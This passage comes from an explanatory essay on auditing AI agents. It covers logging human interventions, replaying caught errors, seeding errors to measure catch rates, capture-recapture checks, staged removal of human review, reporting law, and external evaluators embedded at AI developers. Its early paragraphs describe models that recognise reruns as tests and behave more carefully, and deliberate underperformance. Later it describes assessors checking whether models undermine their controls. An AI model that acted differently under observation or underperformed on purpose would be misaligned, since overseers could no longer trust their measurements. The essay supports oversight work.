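Reruns also have limits. An agent may have used a website that has since changed, or emailed a supplier who won't answer the same message twice. Companies would have to store those responses and play them back, which works only as long as the agent makes the same requests. One rerun also proves little, because the model's answers vary. If an agent makes a dangerous error in 1 percent of attempts at a task, 100 reruns still have a 37 percent chance of showing none.

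A harder problem is that a model may recognize a rerun as a test and behave more carefully. Kasneci and Kasneci caution that good behavior under one form of oversight may not carry over to another with different tools or monitoring. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, so developers take the possibility seriously. A language model might infer that it is being tested from an odd file name or a customer with an implausible address, whereas a car on a test track can't detect that a pedestrian is a dummy unless its makers program it to.

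An auditor can use the logs to partly check whether reruns reflect how the agent behaves in real use, by rerunning ordinary tasks it has already done and comparing the results. If the agent skipped a required approval in 3 percent of the live runs but only 0.1 percent of the reruns, the reruns are not a fair sample of its behavior, and the auditor should rely on the live logs instead.

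## How to audit an agent that works among people

A company can combine logs, reruns and deliberate tests to estimate how often its software agent makes dangerous errors and how many of them people catch. In an invented example, an online shop's agent answers customers, issues refunds and changes account details, and employees approve each refund and account change before it takes effect. Over 10,000 tasks, three of the agent's errors got past the employees and did harm. The audit estimates how many errors would have done harm without the employees' checks.

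### Deciding what counts as dangerous

The shop should define a dangerous error before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, a manager who wants the agent to do well can decide, one case at a time, that each mistake was too small to count. In this shop, an error is dangerous if, without anyone stepping in, it would:

- pay out at least $20 that the shop doesn't owe, or withhold at least $20 that it does
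- give someone control of another customer's account
- show someone another customer's personal details
- close an account that the customer wanted to keep

The definition also needs a deadline, so here employees catch an error only if they stop it before the money leaves or the account changes. If a customer later spends an hour on the phone getting a charge reversed, the shop counts that as a harm even though it returned the money. Each wrong decision counts as one error, so a batch of 300 duplicate refunds is a single error with a large cost.

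Two people should then independently apply the definition to the same 100 old cases. If they often disagree, the definition needs rewriting. Once they agree on nearly all cases, the shop dates the final version and gives a copy to someone outside the company, so that nobody can quietly change it later.

### Recording what employees do

Next, the shop logs every time an employee refuses, edits or reverses one of the agent's actions. Each entry gives the agent's proposed action, the employee's response, the time left before the deadline, and the agent's version and approval settings. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend also recording, for every action, the evidence behind it, how uncertain the system was, and which rule authorized it.

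Such records help the shop choose the right repair. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that usually looks up a person's order history but gives generic advice when it reaches the system's limit on requests. A refund agent with the same problem might guess an amount, and the employee who corrected it would see only a wrong number. A record of the failed lookup would show that the shop needs to raise the limit.

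Employees will skip the log if it takes long to fill in, as the hospital nurses skipped reporting, so most entries should need only a click and a few words. Observers can check for repairs the log misses by sitting with employees on randomly chosen shifts, as in the cockpit audit. They might find one employee correcting the agent's amounts in a spreadsheet at the end of each day. The shop would then add that kind of repair to the log and restart the count.

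Observers are unlikely to see enough errors to estimate a rate. If employees catch about 50 dangerous errors in 10,000 tasks, someone who watches 1,000 tasks will see about five catches. But observers can find out whether the people who approve the agent's work are able to check it. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that reviewers may lack the time, evidence or authority to do more than approve. An employee who has ten seconds per refund and can't open the order history lacks both time and evidence.

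### Replaying the catches

Employees stepped in 212 times during the 10,000 tasks, and 61 of those cases seem to meet the definition of a dangerous error. The auditor replays each of the 61 cases 20 times without the employee, in a safe copy of the shop's systems, for a total of 1,220 runs.

In 14 of the 61 cases, most runs ended with either the agent withdrawing the action or the payment system blocking it. The employees did no harm by stepping in, but they probably weren't needed. The other 47 count as catches. A stricter auditor could add up the probability of harm in all 61 cases instead of sorting them into two groups.

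### Planting errors that cannot reach a customer

The log contains only the errors that employees caught. Rechecking approved tasks is an inefficient way to find the ones they missed. If employees missed three errors in 10,000 approved tasks, someone who rechecked 1,000 of those tasks at random would have about a 73 percent chance of finding none.

The shop can measure the catch rate directly with seeded errors, known mistakes that it places in the approval queue as if the agent had proposed them. Each error involves an invented customer, and the payment and account systems reject any action on that customer's account, even if an employee approves it. Someone outside the review team tests this block before the first error goes in and every day after that.

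The shop also has to avoid planting too many errors at once. Planting 200 in 10,000 tasks would make dangerous errors five times as common as usual, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the measured catch rate would be too high. If the shop spreads the 200 over 100,000 tasks, it adds only 20 errors per 10,000 to the 50 or so already there. At 10,000 tasks a week, the test takes ten weeks.

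Employees catch 188 of the 200. The rest of the calculation is short:

- catch rate = 188 ÷ 200 = 94%
- all dangerous errors = 47 ÷ 0.94 = 50
- errors that escaped = 50 − 47 = 3

The safety record shows three harms in 10,000 tasks, but the agent alone would have caused about 50, or 17 times as many.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 90 to 96.5 percent, which implies that about two to five errors escaped. The count of 47 could also have been higher or lower by chance. Allowing for that, the agent's underlying error rate could plausibly be from 37 to 66 per 10,000 tasks, which is still at least 12 times the recorded harm.

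The three harms already on record are a useful check on the estimate of three escapes, because the shop learned of them from complaints and its accounts, not from the seeded errors. If the shop had found 12 harms, the estimate would almost certainly be too low. Finding none would be less informative, because that would happen by luck about 5 percent of the time even if the estimate were right. Some harms also take months to surface, so the shop should count again later.

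### When planted errors are easier to spot

The calculation assumes that employees catch real errors as often as planted ones. If the planted ones are easier, the estimate can be badly wrong. The employees caught 47 real errors in every row of this table, and only their true catch rate differs:

| True catch rate for real errors | Dangerous errors in 10,000 tasks | Errors that escaped |
|---|---|---|
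| 94% | 50 | 3 |
| 85% | 55 | 8 |
| 70% | 67 | 20 |
| 50% | 94 | 47 |

At 50 percent, the audit would report three escapes when there had been 47. The estimate of the agent's own error rate would be less distorted, too low by a factor of less than two.

Planted errors are likely to be too easy to catch if someone invents them, since people tend to invent the mistakes they already know to look for. The shop should copy real errors instead, changing the names and amounts, and include as many as possible that once got past the employees. To check that the planted errors look realistic, it can mix them with real ones and ask people who haven't seen either to tell them apart. But most of the real errors available for comparison are ones that somebody caught, so even this test leans toward easy cases.

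The shop should also do the calculation separately for each type of error, because employees may catch some types more often than others. For example, half of the 200 planted errors might be duplicate refunds, of which employees caught 99, and half account changes without a proper identity check, of which they caught 89. If 12 of the 47 real catches were duplicate refunds and 35 were account changes, the estimate is 12 ÷ 0.99 plus 35 ÷ 0.89, or about 51 errors in all, with four or five uncaught instead of three. Most of the uncaught errors would be account changes, which can do far more damage than duplicate refunds.

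### Checking with a second team

Capture–recapture gives an estimate that doesn't depend on planted errors. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

In the shop, a second team goes through the same 10,000 tasks without seeing what the employees decided. If the two reviews are independent, the employees should have caught the same share of the second team's finds as of all dangerous errors. The total is therefore

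all errors = found by employees × found by second team ÷ found by both

If the second team finds 40 errors and the employees had caught 38 of them, the estimated catch rate is 95 percent and the estimated total is 47 × 40 ÷ 38, or about 49 errors. That rate is close to the one for the planted errors, although with a sample of only 40 the true rate could be anywhere from about 83 to 99 percent. If the employees had caught only 32 of the 40, the estimated catch rate would be 80 percent and the total would be about 59, of which about 12 escaped. The shop should then suspect that its planted errors were too easy to catch.

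The reviews are rarely independent, because the same errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose there are 80 dangerous errors, 40 obvious and 40 subtle, and each team catches 95 percent of the obvious ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones. Each team finds 46 errors, and about 38 of these are found by both, so the formula estimates a total of 56. That is 24 too low, because nearly all the overlap comes from the obvious errors.

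Capture–recapture is therefore better at showing that an estimate is too low than at confirming one that looks right. The second team can reduce the problem by using different evidence from the employees. If the employees read the agent's explanation of each refund, the second team could compare bank payments with delivery records, which would reveal some errors that look convincing on the screen.

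### Reducing human help in stages

The shop can now predict what would happen if employees checked less. If they stopped reviewing a random 40 percent of tasks, the shop should expect about 22 harms per 10,000 tasks instead of three. Choosing which tasks to stop reviewing would work much better. Refunds under $100 to the card that paid for the order might account for 4,000 of the 10,000 tasks but only 4 of the 50 dangerous errors. If employees stopped reviewing only those refunds, they would save the same amount of time, and the total would rise to about seven harms, with each added harm costing less than $100.

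Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a similar division. Agents could carry out low-risk actions automatically, a person would confirm medium-risk ones, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. For this shop, small refunds could count as low-risk, and changing the email address that controls an account could count as high-risk.

Four errors are too few to justify ending review of small refunds at once, so the shop does it gradually. It picks refunds at random to go without approval and compares them with reviewed refunds from the same weeks. At the start of each stage, it sets a number of dangerous errors that will end the trial:

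| Stage | Small refunds without approval | Errors expected | Stop at | Chance of stopping if the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 2% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 3% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 20 | 30 | 2% |

In the first stage, the shop holds each payment for a day while a separate team checks it, so an error only causes customers a delay. In the later stages, the money goes out immediately and the team checks afterwards. If the true error rate were three times the predicted rate, the first stage would have only about a 35 percent chance of stopping the trial, while the second stage would have a 93 percent chance.

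Some events, such as a loss of more than $1,000, should stop the trial regardless of the count. The shop should also keep planting errors in the tasks that employees still review, and stop the trial if they catch clearly fewer than 90 percent of them. The person who decides whether to stop should not be someone whose budget benefits from fewer reviewers. The reviewers should keep their jobs at least until the last stage ends, because the shop can't easily restore their reviews once it has dismissed them. A new version of the agent needs its own test, starting with the planted errors.

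### Costs and objections

The second review takes the most time. At two minutes per task, 10,000 tasks take 333 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's work. Preparing 200 realistic errors at half an hour each takes another 100 hours. A large retailer can easily afford this before cutting a department. A small shop could skip the second review and rely on planted errors, but it should then be less confident about subtle mistakes.

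The audit shows how carefully each person works, so a manager could use it to decide whom to dismiss. In the cockpit audits, a signed agreement with the pilots' union ruled out discipline. The shop could also rule out discipline, tell employees in advance that it plants errors, and have an outside organization keep the individual results and report only on whole teams. The shop then couldn't use the audit to find its weakest reviewer. That seems acceptable, since employees who feared for their jobs would review unusually carefully during the test and the catch rate would mean little.

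Planted errors don't involve real customers, but the later stages of the trial do. The shop can tell customers that software handles small refunds, let them ask for a person instead, and compensate them for time spent correcting mistakes. Pedestrians never agreed to take part in a robotaxi trial and can't opt out, and nobody should plant a dangerous maneuver on a public street. A robotaxi company would have to test planted errors in simulation or on a closed track, and study how people react by using recordings of unstaged encounters.

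An employee who approved a wrong refund has good reason to keep quiet about it if they expect to be blamed. American aviation has handled the same problem since 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of close calls and mistakes. The FAA pays for it but NASA runs it, because pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

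The shop could adopt nearly the same terms, with an outside body receiving the reports and an exception for fraud. Confidential reports are a good way to learn what kinds of errors occur, but they give little information about how often, because nobody knows what share of mistakes people report.

If a manager's bonus depends on the catch rate, the manager can train employees to recognize planted errors by some quirk of the invented accounts, which would raise the catch rate without making customers safer. An outsider should therefore design the planted errors, change them regularly and keep them secret from the review team's managers. The shop should publish the raw counts and how it defines the catch rate along with any percentage, and compare the results with complaints and bank records, which are harder to manipulate. These steps don't fully solve the problem, so it would be wise not to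 tie bonuses to the catch rate at all.

### What the law makes companies report

Outsiders can see little of this evidence, even for robotaxis, whose safety data are unusually public. Federal rules require reports of crashes but not of near misses, and the robotaxi companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff step in.

California has gone furthest among American states. Companies that test cars there already report safety drivers' takeovers, but these reports leave out driverless cars, which have no safety driver. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a broad revision of the rules, approved on April 28. According to Inside Global Tech, the revision tightens the requirements for reporting and safety cases but leaves in place the state utilities commission's separate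 rules for robotaxis. A background paper from the California Assembly (2026) lists the DMV's collection of operating data and its new enforcement tools among the revision's three major parts. The provisions on emergency response took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

More reporting to the DMV should help auditors measure how often people compensate for a car's errors, but how much it helps depends on what the reports contain. A report that a car stopped in traffic shows that something went wrong. To work out a catch rate, an auditor would also need to know whether a remote worker got the car moving again and how many drivers had to brake or swerve around it.

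Regulators can act on evidence of danger even when there has been no crash. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways over driving that had injured nobody, and Paoletto reports that Waymo then restricted its freeway service in other states while it evaluated the cars' performance.

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in cars in use and report critical ones to the authority that approved the car. The car must also record each time the driver intervenes by overriding the system, but manufacturers don't have to publish a total. The regulation doesn't bind Waymo in the United States, because the country isn't party to the agreement behind it. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems that includes in-service monitoring and reporting.

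For AI systems in general, the best-known duty is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Article 73 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days if someone dies and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident is serious only if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

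- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The duty doesn't cover an error that somebody caught in time, because the error has led to none of these. The shop's agent would probably fall outside Article 73 anyway, because the Act's high-risk uses are things like hiring and credit scoring, and an $80 refund to the wrong person is unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

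The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the duty's start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules that the duty depends on, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, but it too covers harm, not near misses.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

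Two leading AI developers have recently let outsiders examine evidence that the law doesn't require them to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

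METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could also disclose that this evidence had been redacted and tell readers which conclusions depended on it.

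According to an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely but made no redactions. The reviewers had worked only from an internal company report, so their review presumably contained less to hide. Deeper access seems to produce better-informed conclusions that outsiders are less able to check.

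A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report on research speed. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the withheld material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11. Confidential disclosure seems a reasonable compromise because it would let someone outside both organizations check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

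OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms at OpenAI are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for problems such as deception, and says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like".

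OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI turned down. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Some of the limits would especially hinder anyone studying compensation, because people often mention repairs only informally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack chat. An engineer might mention there having cleaned up after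 an agent. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The assessors' remit does include some data on interventions. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that Apollo will receive records of interventions in training and of behavior that monitoring systems flagged, and that METR will see monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run. These records could help show how often OpenAI's safeguards catch a model misbehaving. METR is also looking for failures that the company's monitors missed, much as the shop's second team looks for errors that employees approved.

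But the first assessments at OpenAI concern training and internal use of its models, and METR's published assessment at Anthropic concerned the speed of research. None of these covers how often people at other companies correct the agents they buy. The log of stopped refunds belongs to the shop, so an insurer or regulator would have to ask the shop for the log to learn the agent's catch rate.
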